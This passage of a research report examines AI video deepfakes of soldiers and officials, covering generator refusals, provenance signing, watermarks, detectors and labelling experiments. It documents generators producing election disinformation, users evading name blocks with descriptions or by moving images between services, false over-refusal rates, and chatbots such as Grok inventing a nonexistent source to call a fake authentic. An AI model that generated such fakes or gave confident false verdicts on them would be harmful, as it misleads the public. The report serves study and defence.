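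### Other generators

Refusals vary widely between companies. In October 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six generators to show 15 public figures at a protest. According to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), Grok allowed all 15, and Meta's generator refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half. Sora refused to show anyone who had not opted in, although the detection company Reality Defender had managed to make deepfakes with it within a day of its release. Google's Gemini, until recently among the strictest, produced realistic images of Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

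Some apparent refusals may be failures to generate the requested scene well. Ma and colleagues used a language model to rate the output of five older video generators for harm, with lower scores meaning safer output. On misinformation, Runway's Gen-3 Turbo averaged 1.0, compared with 23.2 for Kling 1.0 and 30.6 for the open model CogVideoX. But Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest quality score of the five in that category, so its low harm score may reflect poorly generated scenes as well as blocked requests.

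The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested AI tools between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing false content, including a fake federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible and a picture of an invented raid on people registering voters. Ahmed gives examples but no refusal rates, so the results are not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 80%.

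The center repeated its image tests on six generators in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company, apparently OpenAI. In the first round, the slower version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo without a mark calling it fictional, while the faster version removed the mark on request. In October, the slower version refused to make the memo at all, and the faster one drew it as a cartoon. Meta AI, by contrast, produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

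### The written rules

OpenAI and Google both forbid deception, but in different terms. OpenAI's rules for Sora prohibited "misleading others through impersonation, scams, or fraud". That wording doesn't require the impersonated person to exist, so it arguably covered posing as a soldier. OpenAI also had a much clearer rule that Sora would not generate public figures from a text description unless they had opted in.

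Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids impersonating "an individual (living or dead)" to deceive people without explicit disclosure. This clause does not cover an invented sergeant, because he is not a real person. Another clause, against misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, would probably cover a video of a soldier announcing a mutiny, but it is harder to apply to one of a soldier who only says that he is cold and misses his mother. Both clauses require an intent to deceive, and Google also allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes.

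OpenAI's current rules on politics mostly concern elections. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A single clip of a soldier calling the president a con man might not break this rule, especially in a year when the president isn't running for office.

OpenAI has a simpler solution for images about elections. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* explains that the company uses a cartoon style so that nobody mistakes an image for documentary evidence, while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. The advantage is that OpenAI doesn't need to guess what the user wants. A satirist can still use a cartoon general, but the image would be of little use in a hoax. The same rule for video would restrict anyone making a realistic film.

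xAI, the maker of Grok, may have looser rules. In the Brennan Center's tests, Grok generated a response saying that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities, though chatbots do not reliably describe their makers' policies.

### Faces and uniforms

A company can protect a named person fairly mechanically. It can block the name in prompts. It can also encode the faces of public figures as numbers, compare them with encoded faces from uploads or finished clips, and block close matches.

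Users can try to get around a block on a public figure's name by describing the person instead. On 10 October 2025, NewsGuard asked Sora for "Ukraine's wartime chief" and got a video of a man resembling Volodymyr Zelensky in military-style clothes outside a villa. Five days later, the same request failed from several accounts, as did "a former reality TV star turned president". The company can fix gaps like this because it knows whom it is trying to protect.

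An invented soldier's face should match nobody on the list, and neither should that of any fictional soldier in a war film. Software could easily recognise the uniform, but uniforms also appear in satire, police training videos and news reconstructions of unfilmed events. OpenAI concedes in the Sora document that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

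#### Four requests

Suppose four people send requests to a video generator. A screenwriter wants a scene of a young National Guardsman in the back of a truck, telling a friend that he can't point a rifle at students. A satirist wants a general declaring war on the canteen's coffee, with the word "satire" across the bottom of the screen. A third person wants a selfie video, "filmed today", of a soldier saying that his unit is refusing orders. The fourth wants a video of General Subramani announcing his resignation.

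Only the request about General Subramani is easy to judge. Under a rule like Sora's, the company blocks it because it names a public figure who hasn't consented. The rule works because it applies regardless of purpose, so it also blocks a joke about the general and would block an accurate reconstruction if he really did resign. Google's written rule permits more but is harder to enforce when the user requests a video, because the company can't yet know whether the user will disclose the use of AI when posting it.

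The only sign of deception in the request for a video of a soldier refusing orders is the phrase "filmed today". A company could refuse requests that contain such phrases, which would stop some careless hoaxers and a few directors of found-footage films. Everyone else would delete the phrase, leaving a request very close to the screenwriter's. Checking the finished clip would not help, because the hoaxer's clip and the screenwriter's could show the same soldier saying the same thing.

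The company can check that a satirist's video shows the word "satire", and could even require it, but it can't stop someone else from cropping the word out later.

A company can therefore decide the case of the named general from the request alone. For the other three cases, it can only allow or ban a whole category, such as realistic people in uniform talking to the camera about current politics. Banning that category would have covered the fake Portland general, but also the satirical "Troops Against Trump", and it would have missed most of the weeping soldiers who talk only about home.

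A company can judge a request by what else the account has asked for. An account that requests forty videos of homesick soldiers in a week is probably not making a film. OpenAI said it combined automated checks with human review to find patterns of misuse, and Google describes a similar mix. Either company can then ban the account.

### Open-weight models, other services and wrongful refusals

None of these checks applies to someone who runs an open-weight model at home. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) used eight open video models to generate 10,800 clips, with each model given the same 1,350 prompts about invented politicians in invented countries. The scenes included press briefings, protests and crisis reports, and many of the prompts gave an invented official a name and a role. Models like these run on a single consumer graphics card and add no mark to their output.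 The clips lasted from about one and a half to five seconds, so an operator who wanted a longer speech would have to join several or use another model.

Using an open model takes more effort than using an app, but motivated people adopt them quickly. Cakiroglu and colleagues note that a community making intimate videos of real people without their consent began using one open video model within about a day of its release.

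Most people don't need to go that far, because they can try another company. In the Brennan Center's tests, Runway generated a picture of a man tampering with mail but replaced the mail ballots in the request with ordinary mail. The testers uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked. Similarly, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* describes tests by the magazine Wired in which ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked prompts that had worked on Grok, while Gemini gave mixed results. A determined user can get whatever the most permissive service allows. The value of refusals depends heavily on how many users are determined, which is unknown. If nine in ten people give up after one refusal, even a filter that can be bypassed prevents most fakes.

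Stricter filters also block more legitimate requests. In OpenAI's tests, its checks wrongly blocked 1.33% of acceptable requests in the political category. Most requests are presumably acceptable, so even this low rate could account for a large share of the blocks. If 100 out of 10,000 political requests broke the rules, the checks would block about 96 of them, plus 132 of the 9,900 acceptable ones, so more than half of the blocked requests would be acceptable. The real share may be lower, since OpenAI tested with prompts designed to be difficult. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's former head of model behaviour, defended looser rules for images by arguing that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what people may create.

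### Which tools operators have used

Open-weight models may matter less than they seem to, because most operators are not experts and will use whatever app is popular. In *How We Tested AI Generated Dance Videos* (2026), The Markup says it chose four commercial generators because they are the most readily available and tend to perform better than open ones. The second reason is getting weaker, since output from the downloadable model LTX 2.3 fooled the students Shykula and colleagues tested.

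The known cases partly support the point about popular apps. Where somebody has identified the generator, it is usually Sora. Sora produced the clips of New York police arresting immigration agents, the Walmart raid posted on Facebook, Sgt. Pepper, at least half of the 21 Ukrainian soldiers that NBC reviewed, and the arrest scene that ZDF broadcast.

But reporters mostly recognised these clips by the Sora logo, or by a length of exactly 10 or 15 seconds. An open model leaves no logo, so the origin of a fake made with one is likely to remain unknown. Many fakes have no known origin, including the Portland general, "Jessica Foster", the soldiers without name tags in Delhi, and Bob, who appeared more than three months before Sora 2 was released. The evidence shows that mainstream tools made many of the best-known fakes, but not that they made most of them.

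It also weakens the excuse that open models make refusals pointless. The people who made the Sora clips didn't need an open model, because OpenAI's own tool generated them despite filters on prompts, uploads and finished videos. OpenAI could have refused more of these requests if it had been willing to restrict invented people in uniform as well as real public figures. The effect might not have lasted, since new AI-generated protest videos kept appearing after Sora closed. But someone who makes videos of fake soldiers for a few euros is more likely to give up after a refusal than an intelligence service is.

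## Provenance data, watermarks and detectors

A company whose generator has produced a video of an invented soldier can mark the clip as machine-made by attaching a signed record to the file or hiding a signal in the picture. If it does neither, software can look for traces that generators leave by accident. The broadcasters' association EBU (2025) sees the work as both spotting fakes and showing that genuine material comes from a trusted source, for example that a general's statement really came from his army.

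### Content Credentials

*Content Credentials* are signed records of where a media file came from and how it has changed since. The standard is maintained by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI. If an army press office films a general's statement and exports it with software that supports the standard, the process has four steps, according to C2PA's explainer.

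1. The software computes a *hash* of the video, a number of fixed length that depends on every part of the file. Changing one pixel gives a different hash, and finding a second video with the same hash is practically impossible.
2. The software writes the hash into a *manifest*, a list of statements about the file, such as when someone made it, with which tool and with what edits. The manifest of an AI-generated video should record that too. In C2PA's guidance for developers, a clip generated from a text prompt carries the value "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" in the field for its source.
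3. The software signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can produce it without the private one. A certificate from a recognised authority states whose key it is.
4. At the viewer's end, another program hashes the video again and compares the result with the hash in the manifest. It then checks the signature and looks for the signer on C2PA's list of trusted signers.

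If somebody redraws the general's mouth, the file's hashes no longer match those in the manifest. If they also write the new hashes into the manifest, the signature check fails. They can replace the manifest with a new one, but they can't sign it with the army's key.

In C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a result of "trusted" means that the record is intact and the signer is on the list, while "valid" means only that the record is intact. A hoaxer who signed a fake soldier with an unknown certificate could therefore get a "valid" result, which many viewers would surely take to mean that the video is real.

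Even a trusted signature does not show that the events in a video are genuine, as C2PA acknowledges. A camera that signs its recordings can show that it filmed a man in uniform on a certain day and that nobody has altered the footage, but the man may still be an actor. The supposed sub-inspector in Delhi could have made a video with a valid signature.

The technology is more useful for defending genuine footage. One of C2PA's examples is a human rights defender who films police violence at a protest with a device that signs its recordings. An organisation then removes the defender's identity with editing software that records the change, and the remaining provenance data improves the chances that a court will admit the video. An officer would find it harder to dismiss that footage as AI-generated than an ordinary phone video.

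### What platforms keep

Most people see these videos on social media, where the signed record has to survive the upload. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters generated a clip with Sora, confirmed that it carried credentials with the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI", and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, and it put the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that they had to click to see.

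Platforms process uploads automatically, so even one clip is decent evidence of what they did to signed video that month. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, were discarding a standard they had helped to run as members of C2PA's steering committee. TikTok and LinkedIn had said a year earlier that they would use the credentials to label AI-generated video.

A larger audit by the publication Indicator checked whether platforms labelled AI-generated posts, rather than whether provenance data survived. Over three weeks, its reporters published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled output from its own tool but no other AI video, and Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

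A missing label doesn't prove that the platform didn't know the content was AI-generated. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who has helped to lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the provenance data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. A platform may therefore have signed data from OpenAI identifying a soldier as AI-generated and still show him without a label.

There has been some progress since the Post's test. C2PA's guidance of July 2026 names LinkedIn and YouTube as platforms that display credentials. That month TikTok announced that it was expanding its detection of AI content and joining C2PA's steering committee, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026). A committee seat is weak evidence of progress, though, since three members owned platforms that failed the test. Uploading one signed clip to the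 same eight platforms again would take an afternoon and provide much better evidence.

### Visible and hidden marks

A watermark in the picture does not depend on the platform keeping a separate record. Sora and Google's Veo put visible watermarks on their videos, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025). OpenAI made Sora's logo move around the frame to make it harder to crop out.

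One of the two weaknesses of visible marks is that they can be covered, as happened with a Spanish clip in October 2025. A TikTok channel called @jaranor.films posted AI-generated scenes set in and around Spain's Congress of Deputies, including crusaders, the medieval knight El Cid on a white horse in the chamber, and five variations on armed soldiers and Civil Guards storming in. The channel's description mentioned AI, and all the videos had the Sora logo. Four days after the channel posted one of the soldier clips, an X account shared a copy with the logo covered and a caption claiming that the army and Civil Guard had just entered Congress to arrest corrupt lawmakers. Thompson matched the copy to the original in *Civil Guard and Army Did NOT Enter The Congress of Deputies*. The soldiers were fairly obviously fantasy when seen on the channel alongside El Cid, but people who saw only the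 copy had neither the logo nor the other videos to suggest that it was AI-generated.

The other weakness is that people ignore the logo even when it is there. The three viral Sora clips of police and antifa protesters still had it, but Rubinson and Chomnalez report that the clips drew millions of views and that many users seemed to believe they were real.

Hidden watermarks are meant to be detected by software, so they do not depend on a viewer's attention. The best-documented system is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works for images and video frames.

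After the generator finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder makes small changes to it that people should not notice. The changes carry a *payload*, a short string of bits that can, for instance, distinguish one generator from another. Later, a second network called the decoder checks a picture for the pattern of these changes, without access to the unmarked original or the user's prompt. If the evidence passes a threshold, the system reports a watermark and can read out the payload. It can also decline to answer when the evidence is unclear.

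Watermark designers have to balance durability, picture quality and payload length. A stronger signal survives more compression and editing but is more likely to spoil the picture, and a longer payload makes it harder to achieve both durability and quality. Lowering the detection threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also produces more false alarms on unmarked pictures. Gowal and colleagues compare systems at a setting where one unmarked picture in 1,000 triggers a false alarm.

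By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its SynthID watermark. Detecting the mark is strong evidence that a clip came from a generator that uses SynthID. It does not show that anybody meant to deceive, because a film-maker's clip of a fictional homesick soldier would carry the same mark. Failing to detect it is very weak evidence that a clip is real, since the clip may come from another company's generator or from an open-weight model that adds no mark.

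Hidden marks also have to withstand deliberate attack. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Attackers could remove a watermark, but forging one may be worse during unrest. If someone put a convincing AI watermark on real footage of soldiers beating a protester, the army could cite the decoder's result as a technical reason to call the footage fake.

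Access to a watermark decoder matters almost as much as how well it works. In October 2025 Google offered its verification service only to selected testers, and OpenAI kept its detector for Sora's hidden watermark internal. OpenAI also told Rubinson and Chomnalez that it had internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora "with high accuracy". The company could therefore probably have settled many disputes about police and soldier clips that fact-checkers were trying to settle by examining shoulder patches. OpenAI now runs a public page that checks images and audio for C2PA data and SynthID watermarks, but it does not accept video.

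C2PA recommends combining the methods. A watermark holds little data, but enough to point to a full signed record stored elsewhere, so software can recover the record after a platform has stripped it. A third technique, *fingerprinting*, stores a numerical summary of the picture or sound and searches for matches later, much as an app recognises a song from a few seconds. These matches are approximate, so they can be wrong.

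### What a missing signature is worth

C2PA gives two rather different answers to whether people should distrust media without credentials. In its deployment guidance, it advises treating such content "cautiously". In its explainer, it answers "Maybe" and adds that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has credentials. A short calculation shows when each answer is right.

Start with the odds that a clip is fake and then learn that it has no credentials. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by

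P(no credentials | fake) / P(no credentials | genuine)

If we assume for now that fakes never carry credentials, the top of the fraction is 1. If 5% of genuine phone videos carry them, the bottom is 0.95 and the factor is about 1.05. A viewer who gave a clip of an unknown soldier a 20% chance of being fake should now say 21%, so the missing record is almost no evidence that the clip is fake. Even 5% may be too high. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), written by a technologist who supports the standard, describes great trouble finding a single online photograph with credentials to show readers.

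Now suppose that an army signs every official statement and that 90% of the copies people see still show the signature. Only 10% of genuine copies lack one, so a missing signature multiplies the odds of a fake by ten. The same viewer should raise their estimate that the statement is fake from 20% to 71%.

| Genuine clips that still show a signature | Factor when it is missing | A 20% chance of a fake becomes |
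|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 20% |
| 5% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 10 | 71% |
| 99% | 100 | 96% |

Signing is therefore much more useful against a fake general than against a fake private, because an army can sign what its press office publishes but not what 100,000 privates film on their own. Most of the benefit also comes as the share approaches 100%. Raising it from 0% to 50% doubles the odds, whereas raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies them by ten. On platforms that behave as all eight did in the Post's test, the army stays in the top row of the table no matter how much it signs.

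Some generators attach credentials that identify their output as AI, so the assumption about fakes is too simple. If platforms kept these credentials and 30% of fake soldier videos still had them, viewers would catch that 30% at once. For phone videos without credentials, the factor would then be 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74, so missing credentials would be slight evidence that a clip was *genuine*.

A bigger problem is that the tenfold figure applies to statements a general would make through his press office. A real general who wanted to criticise the government, as the fake General Subramani did, might well record himself on a phone, since the press office could refuse to publish it. If half of all genuine statements of this kind came out unofficially and unsigned, 55% would lack a signature (the unofficial half, plus a tenth of the rest). The factor would then fall from 10 to 1.8, making the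 check weakest for the kind of message a plotter would want to fake.

Signing does let the general issue a better denial in that situation. A soldier who distrusts the government's fact-checkers can at least confirm that a signed reply came from the army and that nobody has edited it, though he can't tell from the signature whether the general was forced to make it.

### Which governments sign

It is hard to find a government that demonstrably signs its video. The United States has gone furthest in legislation. Section 1524 of its defence act for 2024 includes a pilot programme to test provenance standards on official photographs and videos released through the Defense Visual Information Distribution Service (DVIDS), the military's public media library. A later bill in Congress sought a briefing on the pilot's progress. C2PA wrote in July 2026 that DVIDS visitors can click on an item to see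 its provenance, but the example it links to is a photograph of California's governor at an event about clearing debris, rather than a video.

The Pentagon's wider plans are less certain. BillTrack50's *US S3563* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would have required a roadmap for signing the department's public media by June 2026. The bill was introduced and referred to committee on the same day in December 2025, and no later step is recorded. The Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, guidance from American security agencies dated January 2025, had already urged other organisations to start preparing for the technology without waiting for it to mature.

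Britain began a trial on 6 October 2026 to let journalists and the public confirm that government digital content is official and that nobody has misleadingly altered it. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announces tests on some of this content over "the next few weeks", but does not specify whether video is included. Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, has also run a pilot, which covers images, according to Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day*.

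In early 2025, deepfakes of the French ambassador and Guinean politicians were circulating in Guinea, along with a viral video with the false claim that US forces were training Guinean security forces to attack civilians. The American embassy there began adding credentials and an invisible watermark to photographs, mainly those showing American officials. Dom Guinard of the watermarking company Digimarc explains in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How the U.S. Embassy in Guinea fights misinformation with digital watermarks* that the embassy used both because most Guineans saw its posts on Facebook, which stripped the credentials.

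The embassy's checking page can also show that a picture has valid credentials but did not come from the embassy, which is what people need to know when someone is impersonating it. To check a picture on a phone, someone has to save it, open the page and upload the file. Very few people will do this while a riot is happening outside, but journalists might, and one journalist with a clear answer can reach many viewers. Guinard concedes that the process is not the best experience and wants the check built into browsers and social networks.

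### The praying troops

Signing official video only helps if officials publish real video. On 15 November 2026 President Trump posted a video on his Truth Social account of American soldiers kneeling in prayer in front of planes. The soldiers were AI-generated, and Trump did not disclose this in his caption. Lead Stories' *Trump DID Post AI-Generated Video of Troops Kneeling and Praying* (2026) reports that the site had debunked the same clip on 8 April and traced it to a TikTok account that often posts labelled AI content. One X user who shared the president's post wrote of being "in tears".

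The video weakened a useful rule of thumb, that footage of soldiers on a leader's own account shows real soldiers, though it was unlikely to start a riot. Credentials would not have restored that rule, because an authentic White House signature on the clip would not have made the troops real. According to C2PA's explainer, anyone who re-signs a file with gaps in its history implicitly vouches for whatever happened in those gaps. An office that signs a clip it found on TikTok is therefore vouching for whatever was done to the clip before then.

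An army could deal with this by recording AI use in the manifest, which the standard allows, or by refusing to sign content that shows synthetic people. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19* (2025) governs how the department's public affairs staff use AI, including to create content, and contains a decision matrix for generative tools. But it applies only to the department and its components, so it doesn't cover the president's social media account, which may be the most widely followed source of official military imagery.

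### Automated detectors

Most clips in circulation have neither a signed record nor a readable watermark, so people turn to detectors, which are models trained on real and generated media to tell the two apart. A detector gives a score, like the 99.7% that Hive Moderation gave the Portland general. The Washington Post reports that detectors have proved unreliable and that social media platforms have not widely deployed them.

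When fakes are rare, even a good detector can, like a suspicious viewer, flag more genuine clips than fake ones. If a platform scans 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine clips will flag 95 fakes and 198 genuine clips.

- Of the 100 fakes, it flags 95 and misses five.
- Of the 9,900 genuine clips, it flags 198.

Of the 293 clips flagged as AI-generated, 198 (about two-thirds) are real. Some of these could be bystander footage like that of the Minneapolis shootings. A platform that removed them or labeled them as AI would make it easier for the people they incriminate to dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

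The result depends heavily on the share of fakes. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist who examined the Gabon video, estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). If 5,000 of the 10,000 clips were fake, the same detector would flag 4,750 of them and 100 genuine ones, so 98% of the flagged clips would be fake. Farid's estimate presumably covers more than soldiers and police, and the share of fakes in any given feed could be far lower.

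This is why a detector can be useful to a fact-checker but dangerous as an automatic filter. A fact-checker usually runs it on a clip that already looks suspicious because of garbled insignia or an implausible story, so the chance that the clip is fake is high even before the test. A second detector would also help. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, both tools would flag about 90 of the original 100 fakes and only four of the 9,900 genuine clips. Real detectors probably share many errors, for instance on blurry or heavily compressed video, so two matching scores are weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

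At the setting Gowal and colleagues use for comparison, a watermark decoder would wrongly flag about ten of the 9,900 genuine clips instead of 198. But it finds only fakes that carry its own mark. If 40 of the 100 fakes came from a generator that uses SynthID and the marks all survived, the SynthID decoder would catch those 40 and miss the other 60.

Another kind of detector looks for a particular person. In November 2026 TikTok introduced a tool that lets politicians and accounts with large followings find and report AI-generated videos that use their image without consent, according to CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). The tool could help a minister who is deepfaked, but it would not help with an invented soldier like Bob.

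Many people skip these tools and ask a chatbot, which is usually a mistake. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports on a NewsGuard test in which ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of the videos made by Sora, which is also an OpenAI product. Grok classified one clip as authentic because it supposedly came from "Sora News", a programme that does not exist. ChatGPT warned users that it was unsuited to the job in only 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%.

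Gemini did much better with pictures from Google's own generator, identifying them correctly in all five of NewsGuard's tests even though the testers had removed the watermarks, presumably the visible ones. Five tests is a small sample, but the contrast makes sense if Gemini was detecting a hidden mark that Google had embedded while ChatGPT was relying on appearance.

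## Labels shown to viewers

A platform that knows a clip is AI-generated must still decide what to tell viewers. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) calls a label *process-based* if it describes how the media was made ("AI-generated") and *harm-based* if it warns that the media could mislead ("false", "manipulated"). A hybrid label does both.

A process label describes how a file was made, so software can attach it within seconds if it finds signed provenance data or a watermark. A harm label requires somebody to judge what is true, which takes longer and causes more disputes. President Trump's video of praying troops could have been labeled "AI-generated" without much dispute, but labeling it "misleading" would have started an argument about what he meant by posting it. However, if an invented soldier says that his unit is refusing orders, viewers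 who see the label "AI-generated" learn that the soldier does not exist, but not whether any real unit is refusing orders.

A label that describes only how an image was made leaves out why AI was used. A newspaper's generated image that hides a protester's identity could get the same label as a hoaxer's image of an invented policeman. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes work by Li and Lu, who found that people responded better to a generated news image when told that it protected someone's privacy than when told that it saved money.

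### Who attaches the label

Most platforms rely on their users to label AI-generated content, according to Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn require people to disclose realistic synthetic content that could mislead. Platforms usually label the output of their own generators automatically, and several also read provenance data from other companies' tools. A generator's maker can also put a visible mark in the picture.

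Labels that rely on users to disclose AI use tend to end up on the least deceptive clips, because hoaxers skip the disclosure that honest satirists make.

### What the wording changes

Wittenberg and colleagues tested different labels on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post, either unlabeled or with one of the labels. The post contained a misleading AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already exposed. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

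In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 moves a typical viewer from the middle of 100 viewers who saw no label, ranked from most to least sceptical, to about 44th place, and a drop of 0.27 to about 39th. In the second experiment, a hybrid label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

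The plain "AI-generated" label had almost no effect on whether people said they would share the post. The estimates were drops of 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations, and neither was distinguishable from zero. This is a weakness during unrest, because people who receive a shared clip may see a copy without the label. The three labels in the first experiment that did not mention AI all reduced sharing. These experiments used still images, but *From AI labels to trust* reports a similar result for video. Labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust or the intention to share.

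Labels do even less to weaken arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The messages were no less persuasive when readers were told that AI had written them. This is reasonable, since the quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. Labels ought to matter more for a soldier's account of what he saw, because the account is worthless as evidence if the soldier doesn't exist.

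### Viewers who know the video is fake

People do not discount false testimony as much as they should. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The first two used a one-minute video in which an invented local government official seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. The third used an invented vegan influencer who confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, and some read only that deepfakes exist.

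The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty because of what the video contained. Among people who saw a version of the Carter video with the confession obscured by noise, 10.4% did so.

| Video | No warning | "Deepfakes exist" | "This is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, genuine | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
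| Influencer, fake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, genuine | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning clearly helped, but about half of the people who read it still relied on the fake confession. Doubt about the warning only partly explains this, because across the three experiments, between 45% and 54% of the warned participants who said they believed the video was fake still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

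Carter exists only inside the experiment, so participants may have treated the video as part of a story, much as a filmgoer can think a character guilty while knowing that an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out as an explanation for their result. Someone who sees a fake general on a phone can look for news from the real army, but participants had no other source to check.

In the rows for genuine videos, the share of people who relied on the real Carter recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8% when Clark and Lewandowsky falsely told them it was a deepfake. The groups had only 38 or 39 people, and the drop was much smaller for the influencer, but this is some evidence that wrongly labelling genuine footage would add to the liar's dividend. The general warning had a related problem, because it lowered belief in both confessions without making people more likely to think the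 video they had watched was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings at all.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with an invented witness, a figure closer to the invented soldier. In each experiment, 1,250 British participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake of a woman who said she had seen a local politician at the wheel. Viewers given a deepfake warning thought the politician less likely to be guilty than unwarned viewers did, but more likely than people who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The warning and the damaging introduction together removed only about half of the video's effect.

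British participants also found her more convincing with an Indian accent than with a British one, which was not the effect Spearing and colleagues had predicted. People may notice flaws more easily in speech like their own. If so, a fake Ukrainian soldier should be more convincing to foreigners than to Ukrainians.

The warnings in these experiments were much harder to miss than a real label. Spearing and colleagues showed theirs alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Some of Wittenberg's participants still said they had overlooked the small banner under the image, and people scrolling through a feed are presumably more likely to miss a small notice like the one on the French coup video.

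### Clips without a label

If some fakes carry labels, viewers may infer that the rest of the feed is genuine. Researchers call this the *implied authenticity effect*. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for it among 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw twelve posts, half of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and rated whether the events had happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, and a third group saw no labels.

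Labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The "misleading" label did not lower it more than the "AI-generated" label, but the small print under "misleading" also mentioned AI, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording. The perceived authenticity of unlabelled images was 0.019 higher in the groups that saw labels.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of when partial labelling does more harm than good. If a platform labels a share *s* of the fakes, the average change in how authentic fakes seem is

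−0.091*s* + 0.019(1 − *s*)

This is zero when *s* is about 17%. Indicator's audit found that platforms correctly labelled about a third of its AI-generated posts, and at that rate the average falls by 0.018, so labelling still helps slightly. The formula assumes that the gain for unlabelled images stays the same whatever share the platform labels, which nobody has shown. It also averages over all fakes, but the unlabelled ones probably include most of the deliberate hoaxes.

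The gain may also have been mainly for genuine images, which would be welcome. Pawelczyk and colleagues found an increase of 0.024 for real photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. Neither the second increase nor the difference between the two was statistically significant.

Larger experiments have not settled the matter. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 respondents, reports that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* reports a total effect near zero, because labels made unlabelled synthetic images seem more authentic by comparison but also made people more suspicious in general. The effect is probably real but small, and may well change as people get used to labels.

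Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI-generated images made people worse at judging some claims, a side effect that matters more during riots. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge news posts that paired genuine or AI-generated images with true or false claims. People correctly judged false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it was not. But participants who saw labels in the feed were worse at spotting false claims illustrated with genuine photographs and more likely to reject true claims illustrated with AI images. They seem to have treated the label as a sign of whether the claim was true.

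Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured the overall ability to separate true claims from false ones as

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

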